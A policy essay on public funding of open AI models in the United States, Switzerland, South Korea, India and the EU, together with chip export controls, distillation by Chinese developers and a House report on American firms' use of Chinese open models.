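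If the lag shrinks to two months, restricting a closed model costs its developer much of its revenue and gives defenders almost no time. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reported in late June that two security evaluations had already found Chinese systems as capable as the best American models at cybersecurity. If that were generally true, restricting Mythos and Fable would have achieved nothing. The joint British and American tests of Kimi K3 a month later suggest that a gap remained.

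Defenders would then need to start before the closed model's release, while the developer is still using it internally. Open developers could also give defenders notice, as Z.ai did when it held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks. A well-run company can install an urgent fix in two weeks, but that is too little time to search a country's software for flaws.

A six-month delay would help much less against a biological threat, because new vaccines, stockpiles and factories can take years. If a model could substantially help someone cause a pandemic, its developers would have to remove that ability before publishing the weights, or keep the model closed until defences existed. Chinese developers would have to do the same. Amodei thinks Beijing might agree to limited cooperation on this, because a pandemic would threaten China too.

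## Public computing and publicly funded models

American companies publish open models when it suits them, and the Chinese government can stop Chinese companies from publishing theirs. A government that wants a steadier supply can buy computing time for researchers to share, pay a university or nonprofit institute to train a model, or give private firms computing power on condition that they publish what they build. The United States has mostly paid for shared computing, Switzerland has trained a national model, and South Korea has run a contest between companies.

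### Shared computing for researchers

Few university groups can afford enough chips to study large models. Since January 2024, the National Science Foundation (NSF) has run a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) for them, using machines from federal agencies and donations from companies. A researcher submits a short proposal and, if reviewers accept it, gets a fixed amount of time on a particular machine or credit with a cloud company. When that runs out, the researcher has to apply again. In 2023, the task force that designed the resource asked for $2.6 billion over six years, but the pilot has operated on a small part of that.

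Sharing public computing among many projects works well for testing existing models and for small experiments, but not for training a large model. If 500 projects shared 5,000 chips equally, each would have ten. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second each, ten chips would take about 50 years to train the larger version of Apertus, the Swiss model. Nathan Lambert, who started the ATOM Project to campaign for American open models, made the same point in Interconnects' *The White House's plan for open models & AI research*. He worries that academics will end up with plenty of computing but no up-to-date open models to study with it.

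In August 2026 NSF announced $100 million for a newer programme, State and Regional AI Infrastructure Hubs. The hubs bring together state and local governments, universities, companies and philanthropists to give researchers computing and data and to train technical staff. If ten hubs shared the money equally, each could rent about 450 chips for a year at $2.50 per chip per hour.

The Genesis Mission, which the Energy Department leads to speed up scientific research with AI, is much larger. Federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to it by July 2026, according to *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026). The government chose 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications, or at most one in 18. The grants seem modest. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits* (Wilkinson, 2026) described a funding call of $293 million. If all 278 awards came from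 it, they averaged about $1 million.

Genesis funds both science done with AI and a national platform for that work. A project can succeed without producing a language model that anyone can download, so the $5 billion is a poor measure of federal spending on open models.

### When companies supply the public resource

In October 2026, eleven companies promised the Genesis Mission's consortium $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits. Nvidia pledged $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million. The other eight, including Anthropic and Google, pledged the remaining $700 million. NAIRR started in a similar way, with $30 million in chips and software from Nvidia and $20 million in cloud credits from Microsoft.

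In return for their donations, companies learn what national laboratories need, and scientists learn to use the companies' products. Wilkinson found that large teams had to include a private partner to apply for Genesis money, and that the winning teams included more companies than universities, laboratories or nonprofit organisations.

However, the government depends more on the companies than they depend on it. The $2.4 billion would have paid for about three weeks of Anthropic's computing in the third quarter of 2026. Eleven large companies could withdraw a gift of that size with little harm to themselves, but a laboratory midway through a three-year study would have to start again with other tools.

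Credits are also worth less than cash. A company counts them at its own prices, so if OpenAI spends 40 cents to provide a dollar's worth of service, its $200 million gift costs it $80 million. During a chip shortage, the gift costs more because OpenAI could have sold that capacity, which also gives it a reason to put paying customers first.

Scientists can run any open model on donated Nvidia or AMD chips, but donated credits for GPT or Claude only let them query a closed model, which rules out research on its inner workings. Researchers who rely on those credits may also hesitate to publish findings that embarrass the donor. The Energy Department could reduce these risks by getting donors to commit for a fixed number of years and by keeping enough computing capacity of its own to finish work already under way.

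### What the AI Action Plan promised

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for "leading open models founded on American values", but it left the decision to release a model to the developer. The government's part was to create a supportive environment. Interconnects reproduced the section on open models, which has five recommendations:

1. Develop a financial market for computing, like those for commodities, so that startups and academics need not sign long contracts.
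2. Get researchers more of the private sector's computing, models and data through NAIRR.
3. Build a permanent organisation to run NAIRR.
4. Publish a new national plan for AI research.
5. Bring companies and others together to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt open models.

None of these commits the government to paying for a model. Lambert welcomed the section and concluded that someone would still have to fund organisations whose main purpose is to release open models, since the leading companies have other priorities.

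The most direct support came in August 2025, when the National Science Foundation and Nvidia promised $152 million to the Allen Institute for AI, the Seattle nonprofit behind the Olmo models, to build fully open models for science. The foundation contributed $75 million, and Nvidia, a chipmaker, contributed $77 million, just over half of the total.

Progress on the five recommendations has been uneven. Company gifts to researchers have grown, mainly through Genesis, and the foundation invited bids to run an operations centre for NAIRR. Short-term computing is still hard to get. If Anthropic had to spend $5 billion on short-notice capacity in one quarter of 2026, a university is unlikely to have found any cheaply.

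The White House also seems to have made open models less of a priority. *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House's 24-page national security technology strategy of August 2026 names 15 critical areas and 12 subfields of AI and autonomy but never mentions open weights. The strategy describes its lists as incomplete, and the White House science office still had to produce a separate plan for AI. The administration has been more consistent about not interfering with developers, and in August it also exempted open models from its security review. In early December 2026 the best American open model was Ergo, which Amazon built for commercial reasons.

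### Apertus and Olmo

Switzerland went further and trained a model at public institutions. In September 2025, its two federal institutes of technology, in Zurich and Lausanne, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They published the training data and methods along with the weights, under a licence that permits commercial use.

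Switzerland had already paid for Alps, a supercomputer that serves many sciences, and already employed the researchers, so the project didn't need a new company or a special data centre. The researchers received an allotment of the machine's time, as climate scientists do, and used up to 4,096 Nvidia chips at once. They trained the larger model on 15 trillion tokens of text, about 40 percent of it in languages other than English. They left out websites whose owners had asked AI companies not to collect their pages, even when they had copies from before the request.

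By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, the larger model took

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10^24 operations

The run used about 6 million chip-hours, which would cost $15 million to rent at $2.50 an hour. That figure excludes salaries, failed experiments and the cost of having a supercomputer available.

The larger Apertus model averaged 67.5 percent on a set of general language tests that its developers ran before post-training. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which had been free to download for fourteen months, averaged 67.3 percent, and a slightly newer Qwen model of similar size averaged 69.8 percent. Apertus was weaker at mathematics and programming. It added little for a business that just wanted a good free model.

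More computing alone would not have closed the gap. Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released less than five months after Apertus came out, was far more capable, though Epoch AI estimates that it took slightly less computing to train. Moonshot used a design called mixture of experts, in which only a small part of the model processes each token, so the same amount of computing can train a much larger model. Moonshot also did far more post-training. A government that wants a competitive model therefore has to pay for people who know these methods, and it must compete for them with Moonshot and Anthropic.

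The Allen Institute's Olmo 3, released in November 2025, shows how cheap a smaller model can be. The institute used 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips for 56 days on its 32-billion-parameter model and put the cost at $2.75 million, assuming $2 per chip-hour. The reasoning version performed nearly as well as a Qwen model of the same size trained on about six times as much text. Paul Allen, a founder of Microsoft, set up the institute with his own money and federal support came later, so Olmo isn't strictly a public model.

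Neither model has become popular compared with the open models that businesses use. Modified versions of Apertus are included in the 4 percent of new modified versions that Lambert and Brand attributed to all European models in February 2026. Those of Olmo are included in the 15 percent attributed to all developers outside China and Europe except Meta.

Popularity is a poor measure of whether the Swiss and American teams met their goals. Researchers can use both models to study the effects of training data, which they can't do with Kimi's weights alone. European agencies can also check Apertus's training data against copyright and privacy law, and both projects train people who can build the next model. These are good reasons for a public body to spend $3 million or $15 million on a training run, even though they don't make either model a replacement for the Chinese ones.

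### South Korea's contest

South Korea has made the largest attempt to get private firms to release open models in return for public computing. In June 2025 the Ministry of Science and ICT invited teams to build a Korean model that would perform at least 95 percent as well as the best models released anywhere in the previous six months. AI Matters' *South Korea Launches Ambitious Project to Build Homegrown AI Model Rivaling ChatGPT* listed the terms. Each team would start with 500 advanced chips and could receive more than 1,000 if it did well. The ministry would pay for training data and help hire researchers from abroad. Every team had to include university students, and the results would be open source.

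Fifteen consortia applied, and the 2025 budget was 200 billion won (about $150 million), according to Asia Business Daily's *Fierce Competition Ignites for Sovereign AI Development*. The ministry planned to choose five teams and drop one every six months until two remained.

| Date | Stage | Result |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Selection | Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research enter |
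| January 2026 | First evaluation | Naver Cloud and NC AI leave |
| February 2026 | Extra selection | Motif Technologies enters |
| August 2026 | Second evaluation | Motif leaves |
| February 2027 (planned) | Third evaluation | Two finalists |

The ministry favoured teams that would let other companies use their models commercially, according to Asia Business Daily's *High Scores for In-House Model Development and Open Source Policies*. Motif, a startup that joined the contest after failing to get in the first time, went further and pledged to open its weights, its code and the software that makes the model run efficiently, according to the same newspaper's *Motif Technologies Selected in Additional Dokpamo Call*. It received 768 Nvidia B200 chips, as many as the teams already in the contest.

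Two of the contestants, SK Telecom and Naver Cloud, supplied the chips under contracts to rent computing to the project, so the ministry gave their own teams none of it for the first year. The arrangement got teams working within months, without waiting for a public data centre, but the other teams relied on two competitors for computing, the resource they needed most.

By the second half of 2026 each of the three remaining teams had about 1,000 B200 chips. 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"*, reports that a ministry official at an August press briefing valued six months' use of them at 40 billion won (about $30 million) per team. That is almost $7 per chip-hour. If each chip does 9 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 1,000 of them can do about 1.4 × 10^25 in half a year, more than twice as many as Kimi K2.5's training took. A Korean team has enough computing for one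 large final run if it uses little on experiments beforehand.

### Disputes over the rules

The first dispute was about what counts as a Korean model. The teams had promised to build theirs from scratch. In January the ministry ruled that Naver Cloud had broken this condition, because the part of its model that processes images used weights from Alibaba's Qwen. Reusing open components is normal and one of the main benefits of open weights. But Korea had a reason to forbid it, because it wanted the ability to build a model without foreign suppliers as well as a good product.

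The ministry dropped two teams at once, leaving three, so it changed its rules and held an extra selection, which Motif won. The rule change drew complaints about fairness, which Lee (2026) recalled in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* when Motif was itself eliminated seven months later.

Motif's elimination was harder to explain. Its model, Motif 3, scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, while Upstage, SK Telecom and LG AI Research went through with scores of 37, 35 and 31. *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026) reports that the ministry ranked Motif 3 tenth in the world and first among models from outside the United States and China.

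The marking scheme accounts for part of this. Benchmarks were worth 40 points, of which the index supplied 25, while expert assessments were worth 35 points and user evaluations 25. Motif complained that its 16-point lead over LG on the index had shrunk to about four in the contest. That is what happens if the ministry simply took the index score as a percentage:

points = 25 × index score / 100

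Motif would then have received 11.75 points and LG 7.75. If the ministry had given the best contestant the full 25 points and scaled the others to match, LG would have received about 16.5 and trailed by 8.5. The official gaps between first and last place were only 2.4 points in the expert assessment and 5 in the user evaluation, so the choice of scale could have changed the result.

The ministry replied that usefulness matters as well as test scores, and that the companies had agreed to the criteria beforehand. Second Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung said Motif had done less well on usability. Usability is a fair criterion, since a model that few companies can use would waste public money. A panel of 185 members of the public contributed 10 of the 100 points, and 안 quoted Ryu as saying that their votes had not affected which contestants advanced. Artificial Analysis found no evidence that any contestant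 had trained its model to memorise the tests.

The ministry has a weaker case for withholding each team's scores, which it said could harm the companies if published. Without the scores, outsiders cannot tell whether Motif lost because customers found its model awkward or because of how the ministry converted one number into another. Motif asked for the scores and a reassessment but said it did not want its place back, and it was still out when the third stage began.

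### From contest to frontier project

The contest's goal of 95 percent also became harder to reach whenever another company released a better model, and much harder with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. In August the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, doubted whether a system designed a year and a half earlier still suited a technology that changed every three to six months. Nam (2026) reported in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* that by September the ministry was considering cancelling the final round.

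South Korea's government kept the contest and added a second project. It plans to invest 4.7 trillion won, about $3.5 billion, in frontier AI from 2027, with 3.9 trillion won for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and 800 billion won for training data (Nam, 2026, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*). Private investors have to match the public money. The government will take shares, possibly in a company set up for the purpose, so that taxpayers receive part of any profit.

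Ryu explained the change at a press conference on 2 October (안, 2026, *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진*). He said that giving each company 1,000 chips would never produce a frontier model, and that the companies themselves agreed Korea should concentrate its resources. He thought it unrealistic to compete on equal terms with the richest American firms, but said that with matching private money, Korea could aim for something close to the best Chinese open models.

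That target is realistic, but a Korean company might reach it just as Moonshot or DeepSeek releases a better model for free. The Korean model would still be worth having if China stopped releasing open models or if Korean agencies refused to use Chinese ones. But government ownership of shares in the developer makes openness harder, because the government will earn more if the company keeps the weights private and sells access. It needs to decide before it invests whether income or openness matters more.

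*Korea bets W4.7tr on frontier AI* (Jie, 2026) reported that the new money is open to companies outside the contest. According to *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다* (이, 2026), the ministry planned to invite bids once parliament had passed the 2027 budget and to choose the recipients around February. The contest's two finalists should be known at about the same time. Each can then join the frontier project or focus on models for particular industries, with 1,000 chips throughout 2027.

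Critics doubt that Korea needs both. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University said that companies and agencies would prefer a frontier model once one existed, which would leave the contest's winners without users (Lee, 2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*). Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University warned against buying the same data twice. Bae answers that many industries need something cheap, fast and specialised. The popularity of small open models supports his view, but a company that wants one can already adapt Qwen.

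Despite the arguments over the contest, four Korean teams scored above 30 on an international index within about a year of its start, and one reached the top ten using public chips worth perhaps $25 million. How much the contest contributed is less clear, because LG, SK Telecom and Upstage were already building models before it began. Its clearest effect was that companies that might have kept their weights private had to release them to compete.

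### India and the European Union

India has subsidised more companies than Korea and required less competition among them. The IndiaAI Mission, approved in March 2024 with about $1.25 billion over five years, pays part of the price when startups and researchers rent chips from private data centres. It also chose companies to build Indian models. The first, Sarvam AI, received the use of 4,096 H100 chips for six months, and in early 2026 it published models of 30 billion and 105 billion parameters. The subsidy means the government doesn't have to run data centres itself, but it pays for computing whether or not the resulting model is any good, whereas Korea stops supporting weak teams by eliminating them.

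The European Union has started with data centres. In February 2025 the European Commission proposed to raise €20 billion for four AI gigafactories, and in April it increased the number to up to five. Each would have about 100,000 advanced chips, ten times as many as Korea's frontier project, and governments and companies would share the cost. However, unless the public funders reserve time for open developers and make publication a condition of using that time, companies could fill the sites with closed models or ordinary commercial work.

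### The ATOM Project's request

The ATOM Project wants the United States to have at least one laboratory that is devoted to open models and has 10,000 or more leading chips. Interconnects' *Towards American Truly Open Models* made the request in August 2025. At the time, Lambert counted five Chinese laboratories whose open models matched or beat the best American ones. Meta was the only large American company that regularly published its best models, and he compared it to a solo runner racing against a team.

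Lambert wants, above all, to concentrate resources. He argues that many small grants would leave every recipient with too few chips to build a leading model, and that NAIRR, though useful, has this weakness. A laboratory would need between fifty and a few hundred staff. It would publish a large model to compete with the best, along with smaller ones for phones and ordinary computers, ideally with their data and code. He would prefer several such laboratories, so that one failure would not end the effort. The money could come from companies, philanthropists or government.

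The 2025 cost estimate was $100 million or more, and the actual cost could be much higher. Renting 10,000 chips at $2.50 an hour each costs $219 million a year, so $100 million lasts about five and a half months. Leading chips also get more expensive each year. Korea has budgeted $2.9 billion for 10,000 Vera Rubin chips, or about $290,000 each, which presumably covers buildings and equipment too. Those chips are much faster than the H100s Lambert was considering, and Korea would own them rather than rent them.

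Lambert has an interest in the outcome, because he helped write the Allen Institute's submission to the White House on the AI Action Plan and the institute is an obvious candidate for the money. His argument for concentration still holds, and Korean officials reached the same conclusion after a year of doing the opposite.

### What public budgets can buy

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent money at a rate of $70 billion a year, including roughly $108 million a day on computing and infrastructure. The table shows how long each public or proposed sum would cover those computing and infrastructure costs.

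| Spending | Amount | Time it would cover Anthropic's computing | What it buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter model | $2.75 million | 37 minutes | 1,024 chips for 56 days |
| Apertus, at rental prices | $15 million | 3 hours | The final run of a 70-billion-parameter model |
| Chips for three Korean teams | $90 million | 20 hours | 3,000 chips for six months |
| NSF regional hubs | $100 million | 22 hours | Shared computing in several regions |
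| ATOM laboratory, low estimate | $100 million | 22 hours | 10,000 H100-class chips for five and a half months |
| Allen Institute grant | $152 million | 34 hours | Several years of fully open models |
| Genesis credits and tools | $2.4 billion | 22 days | Company services for scientists |
| Korean frontier project, public share | $3.5 billion | 33 days | 10,000 Vera Rubin chips and data |
| Genesis, federal agencies | $5 billion | 46 days | AI for science across the government |

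The comparison makes public budgets look less adequate than they are, because much of Anthropic's computing bill is for running models for customers. If that share is two-thirds, as Deloitte forecast for the industry, about $13 billion a year is left for training and experiments. Korea's public investment would then equal about three months of Anthropic's spending on research computing, or about six months with matching private money.

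A developer behind the frontier can also spend less. At $2.50 per chip-hour, Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2.5 implies that the final training run cost about $10 million. Governments can therefore afford to train an open model some way behind the frontier. No public programme in the table could keep up with the frontier itself for a year, which would take a single, much larger state project.

### The case for public AI

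Ganesh Sitaraman and Alex Pascal argue in *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024) that the US government should have its own computing, models and expert staff alongside those of private developers. They worry that a government with only a few possible suppliers pays too much and loses the ability to judge what it buys, as has happened with major weapons. Public capacity would let agencies do sensitive work themselves and bargain harder for the rest. They also want private AI companies to face rules like those for railways and electricity suppliers.

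The Genesis donations show the dependence that worries them. Their argument is also consistent with open models lagging behind closed ones. An agency that can run a good open model on its own machines can refuse an unreasonable offer from a closed developer, even if that developer's model is a few months better. The agency needs staff and computing power for this, but it doesn't need to have trained the model itself. For secret work, it would want a model from its own country or an ally.

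Speed is the most obvious problem. The Korean competition will take about 20 months to get from its call for entries to its choice of finalists. Even the frontier project, which officials regard as urgent, will start five months after they announced it. By contrast, Moonshot released Kimi K3 and its successor a little over three months apart. A public developer can still be useful at the slower pace if it aims for fixed qualities, such as documented data, rather than a percentage of the best model's performance.

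If a dollar buys 40 percent more computing each year, a public machine that was up to date when it opened will, four years later, offer about a quarter as much computing per dollar as new equipment. Private owners have the same problem, but they can sell or borrow against next year's revenue, while a public laboratory usually has to wait for the next budget. Renting avoids old machines but costs more during a shortage, as the Korean price of almost $7 an hour suggests.

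Politics affects who gets the computing. Legislators like to spread money across regions, so a bill that funds a hub in every state is easier to pass than one that funds a single large cluster elsewhere. Korea avoided that by holding a contest, but eliminating companies created a political problem too. Ryu admitted at his October press conference, which Nam covered, that the contest had "created a stigma" for the eliminated companies. Investors and customers may treat a ministry's decision as a judgment of a company's technology, even when the decision depended on a scoring scale.

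Public spending can also push out private work. Governments and companies compete for the same chips and engineers, though spending $100 million would have too small an effect on American prices to notice. The more serious danger is to companies that hope to sell what the public laboratory gives away. Reflection AI raised $2 billion largely to be the American supplier of open models, and its investors might have hesitated if a federal laboratory had promised equally good ones for free. The government could reduce this risk by letting such companies bid for the work.

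A contract of that kind would fill the gap that voluntary releases leave. The government would pay for 10,000 chips for three years, and the winner would have to release a tested open model every six months and document its data. An independent evaluator would score each model on private tests, described to bidders in advance, and publish the scores. If the winner missed two deadlines, the next bidder would take over the chips. The computing would cost about $660 million at $2.50 per chip per hour, or about $1.8 billion at the Korean price for newer chips. The lower figure is 13 percent of what federal agencies have committed to Genesis.

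## Keeping the leading developers at home

Existing public programmes are too small to keep up with the frontier, so a government that wants the frontier within its borders has to rely on private developers and protect their lead. The United States does this mainly by limiting the chips that Chinese competitors can get. It also tries to stop them from copying American models, helps companies build data centres at home, and buys from American developers. Some members of Congress want to restrict Chinese models. Several of these policies would leave Americans with fewer or older open models, although the government wants open models to spread.

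### Chip export controls

Since October 2022, exporters have needed a licence to send the most powerful AI chips to China. The rule also covers chips made abroad with American technology, so it applies to the Taiwanese factories that supply Nvidia. The aim is to keep Chinese developers short of computing power while China can't make enough good chips itself.

Cottier and Bye (2026) measured the shortage at one site for Epoch AI in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*. They counted cooling units in satellite images of Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, to estimate how much power its computers could use, and worked out from Huawei's sales which chips were probably inside. They estimated that about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones were in operation. A 910C does about 76 percent of the work of Nvidia's H100, so the whole site matches about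 81,000 H100s. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, has about 14 times as much capacity.

The estimate could be substantially wrong, but even the top of Cottier and Bye's 90 percent range is a small fraction of Colossus 2, the American site. The range runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, or roughly 3 to 12 percent of Colossus 2. They also think two other Chinese sites may be slightly larger than Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the campus will reach 141,000 H100s in early 2028, at a total cost of $13.3 billion.

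Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power in total as Nvidia, according to Somala and Bye (2026) in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China supplied in 2028, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei has shelved the worldwide launch of its AI chips because Chinese customers want more than it can make. Huawei therefore looks unlikely for now to take over the foreign markets that Nvidia loses, which is what some critics of the controls fear.

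Smuggling has weakened the controls, but nobody knows by how much. The Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If those chips were as good as H100s, they would provide considerably more computing power than Horinger has. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington can't enforce its rules properly until sellers of computing power have to identify their customers.

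Chinese companies could also rent Nvidia chips in other countries, which became the more popular route after the United States cracked down on smuggling in late 2025. Drawing on reporting by The Information, Parekh (2026) says in the newsletter essay *China’s Growing US Tech Eclipse* that Moonshot got most of its access to Nvidia chips this way and relied on it to train Kimi K3.

On 19 November 2026, the Commerce Department issued a rule restricting chip rental. Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using foreign data centres to get around limits on physical shipments. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere will use the chips to provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American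 arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", the measure used in the export rules. An H100 rates about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them would reach the threshold. At the 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip assumed earlier, they would take about seven months to train Kimi K2.5.

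Data centres that already exceed the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the buyer is a qualifying American company. The new rule has already led Moonshot to drop a planned $150 million deal to use Nvidia chips in Indonesia.

### Whether scarcity has slowed Chinese laboratories

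Chinese developers describe the chip shortage as a serious obstacle. DeepSeek's founder said that his company's problem was the embargo on high-end chips and had never been funding. The chairman of the House China committee quoted the remark at a hearing covered by the South China Morning Post. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reported that using Huawei chips had delayed DeepSeek's next model, and that most of DeepSeek's existing service still ran on Western hardware.

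The shortage has also made Chinese developers more efficient. SemiAnalysis gives two examples. Developers process many users' requests in one large batch, so that the chip reads the model's weights from memory once and uses them for every request. They also use some machines to process users' questions and others to generate the answers, because the two jobs place different demands on a chip.

Efficiency doesn't fully make up for a shortage of chips, however. Suppose a Chinese laboratory has a tenth as many chips as its American rival and learns to get twice as much work from each. Its computing power rises to the equivalent of a fifth of the rival's. But if it publishes the method and the rival adopts it, the ratio goes back to a tenth. Chinese laboratories have published many of their methods, so their lasting benefit is smaller than the efficiency gains reported in their papers.

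In August 2026, Just Security published an essay arguing that China's open models had exposed the limits of the American strategy, which it called "designed for a world that no longer exists". The models are weaker evidence for this than they seem. If Moonshot trained K3 largely on rented Nvidia chips, K3 shows that the controls had a gap but gives little evidence of what Moonshot could have done without those chips. Models trained after February 2027 will be a much better test.

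Controls also push Chinese developers towards domestic chips. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that these chips already run popular models and are beginning to train them. Selling China more Nvidia chips might slow this shift, but the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exporting three million Nvidia H200s in 2026 would have given China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. For a government that wants to preserve the lead over the next few years, that is a lot of computing power to give China in order to slow Huawei. The argument for controls will weaken if Chinese factories solve the memory shortage. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026, but 11 times as much in 2028.

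### Action against distillation

According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), three American security agencies assessed in a joint advisory of 8 September 2026 that six leading Chinese developers had run industrial-scale distillation campaigns against American models, probably with their government's awareness. The House Homeland Security Committee adds that the developers used fraudulent accounts and networks of proxies, intermediate computers that hide where a request comes from. These are official allegations, and a lawsuit would require proof.

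Existing law offers several tools, but all of them fit the problem badly.

| Legal tool | What it could address | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Contract law | Breaking terms of service that forbid training a competitor | An American judgment is hard to enforce in China |
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Entering a computer system without authorisation | A distiller may have a working account, though under a false name |
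| Trade secret law | Obtaining secrets by deception | The law allows reverse engineering, and the developer sends its answers to any customer |
| Copyright | Copying protected text | Text that a machine wrote usually has no human author and so no owner |
| Entity List | Supplying American technology to a named foreign company | Z.ai was already on the list when it released GLM-5.3 |

The House China committee wanted Congress to ask the Commerce Department to treat model extraction as industrial espionage, with penalties severe enough to deter it, according to a Bloomberg story in The Edge Singapore.

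Distillation is hard to define as an offence, because a rule based on query volume would also catch some testers and large companies. MeriTalk's *Congress Opens Inquiry Into Chinese AI and Data Security Concerns* describes distillers as sending a model tens of thousands of queries. A tester who runs 16 benchmarks of 1,000 questions each, with five attempts at every question, sends 80,000, and a large company's customer service can send more than that in a day.

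A rule based on how the answers are used would have other problems. Developers routinely distil their own large models into small ones. Businesses use a strong model to write examples and train a cheap model on them for one task, such as sorting complaints. People also post AI-written text online, so a developer that collects web pages will unintentionally train on a competitor's answers. A ban on training with another model's outputs could make all these developers liable, and the large closed companies would have the best lawyers in any dispute.

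Congress could avoid most of this by punishing the deception: false identities, stolen payment details, and proxy networks used to evade a block. Ordinary customers do none of these things. Such a law would still have little force against a company with no staff or property in the United States, so the developers' own defences matter more.

Anthropic and OpenAI have policed distillation much harder since September 2026. According to Parekh, Chinese researchers told The Information that the two companies' newest models give weaker answers to suspicious accounts and leave a statistical fingerprint in their text. In internal discussions in October, DeepSeek researchers estimated that the gap between the best American and Chinese models could grow to nine months, from three to six, if distillation became impossible. They know more about Chinese training than outsiders do, but their estimate is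 still a guess about something that hasn't happened. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro, released in November, was only about two months behind, though Moonshot may have finished collecting its data before the crackdown.

Chinese laboratories can also buy training data. Bot Mutiny says the House committees cited a Forbes report that American data-labelling companies earn about $500 million a year by selling it to Chinese laboratories. These sales are easier to regulate than distillation because the seller is in the United States and knows who the customer is.

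### Power, permits and government purchasing

The United States is short mainly of electricity, and China mainly of chips. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts over 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in China and 56 in the United States. *China's electricity advantage in the AI race* (Yew and Wen, 2026) suggests that China's rapid building of power plants could help it narrow the gap in AI.

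Cheap power lets China run inefficient chips, but it can't make up for a shortage of chips. Epoch AI estimates that the Horinger site uses 170 megawatts, or about 2.1 kilowatts per H100 equivalent. To match Colossus 2 with the same equipment, Huawei would need about 2.4 gigawatts, a tenth of China's data-centre capacity, and about 1.5 million 910C chips. It had sold only 907,000 by the end of March 2026.

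In July 2025, a US executive order told federal agencies to speed up environmental reviews for large data centres and the power lines and plants that serve them, and to offer federal land for these projects. The order addresses only part of the delay, because states approve many power projects and local utilities decide when a new site can connect to the grid. Its effect on frontier development is hard to separate from the effect of the companies' record spending. The reasoning behind the order is still sound, because a developer that can't get power in Virginia may build in the Gulf, where another government would have authority over the building that stores the model's weights.

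Government purchasing has less influence on the leading developers. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic took in almost that much every day in the third quarter of 2026. Federal orders could matter more to a smaller company that publishes open models, especially if agencies promised to buy hosting and support for several years.

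### The House committees' report

The Homeland Security Committee and the House China committee published the most detailed case against Chinese open models on 20 November 2026, after a seven-month investigation. They examined three American companies. Airbnb runs modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. The models handle about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts and summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls each day. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its coding tool Cursor, on a model from Moonshot. Its use of the Moonshot model became public only when an independent developer noticed it.

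The committees found that companies choose Chinese open models because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as frontier models, and that the United States had no open model to match them. In the latest ranking they reviewed, the best American open model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. The committees also concluded that China publishes weights to make other countries dependent, that state money supports the low prices, and that the security risks are growing.

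Their chairmen, both Republicans, compare the situation with Huawei's telecoms equipment. Congress heard warnings about it in 2012, small carriers kept buying it because it was affordable, and taxpayers later funded a $5 billion programme to remove it. The companies' evidence only partly supports the comparison. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that DoorDash would need up to six months to replace one model built into a larger system, but could drop most of the others almost immediately. Airbnb and DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers nothing. The comparison is stronger on the difficulty of tracing the technology, because a company can rename a model and build it into a product, as Anysphere did, and its customers may never find out.

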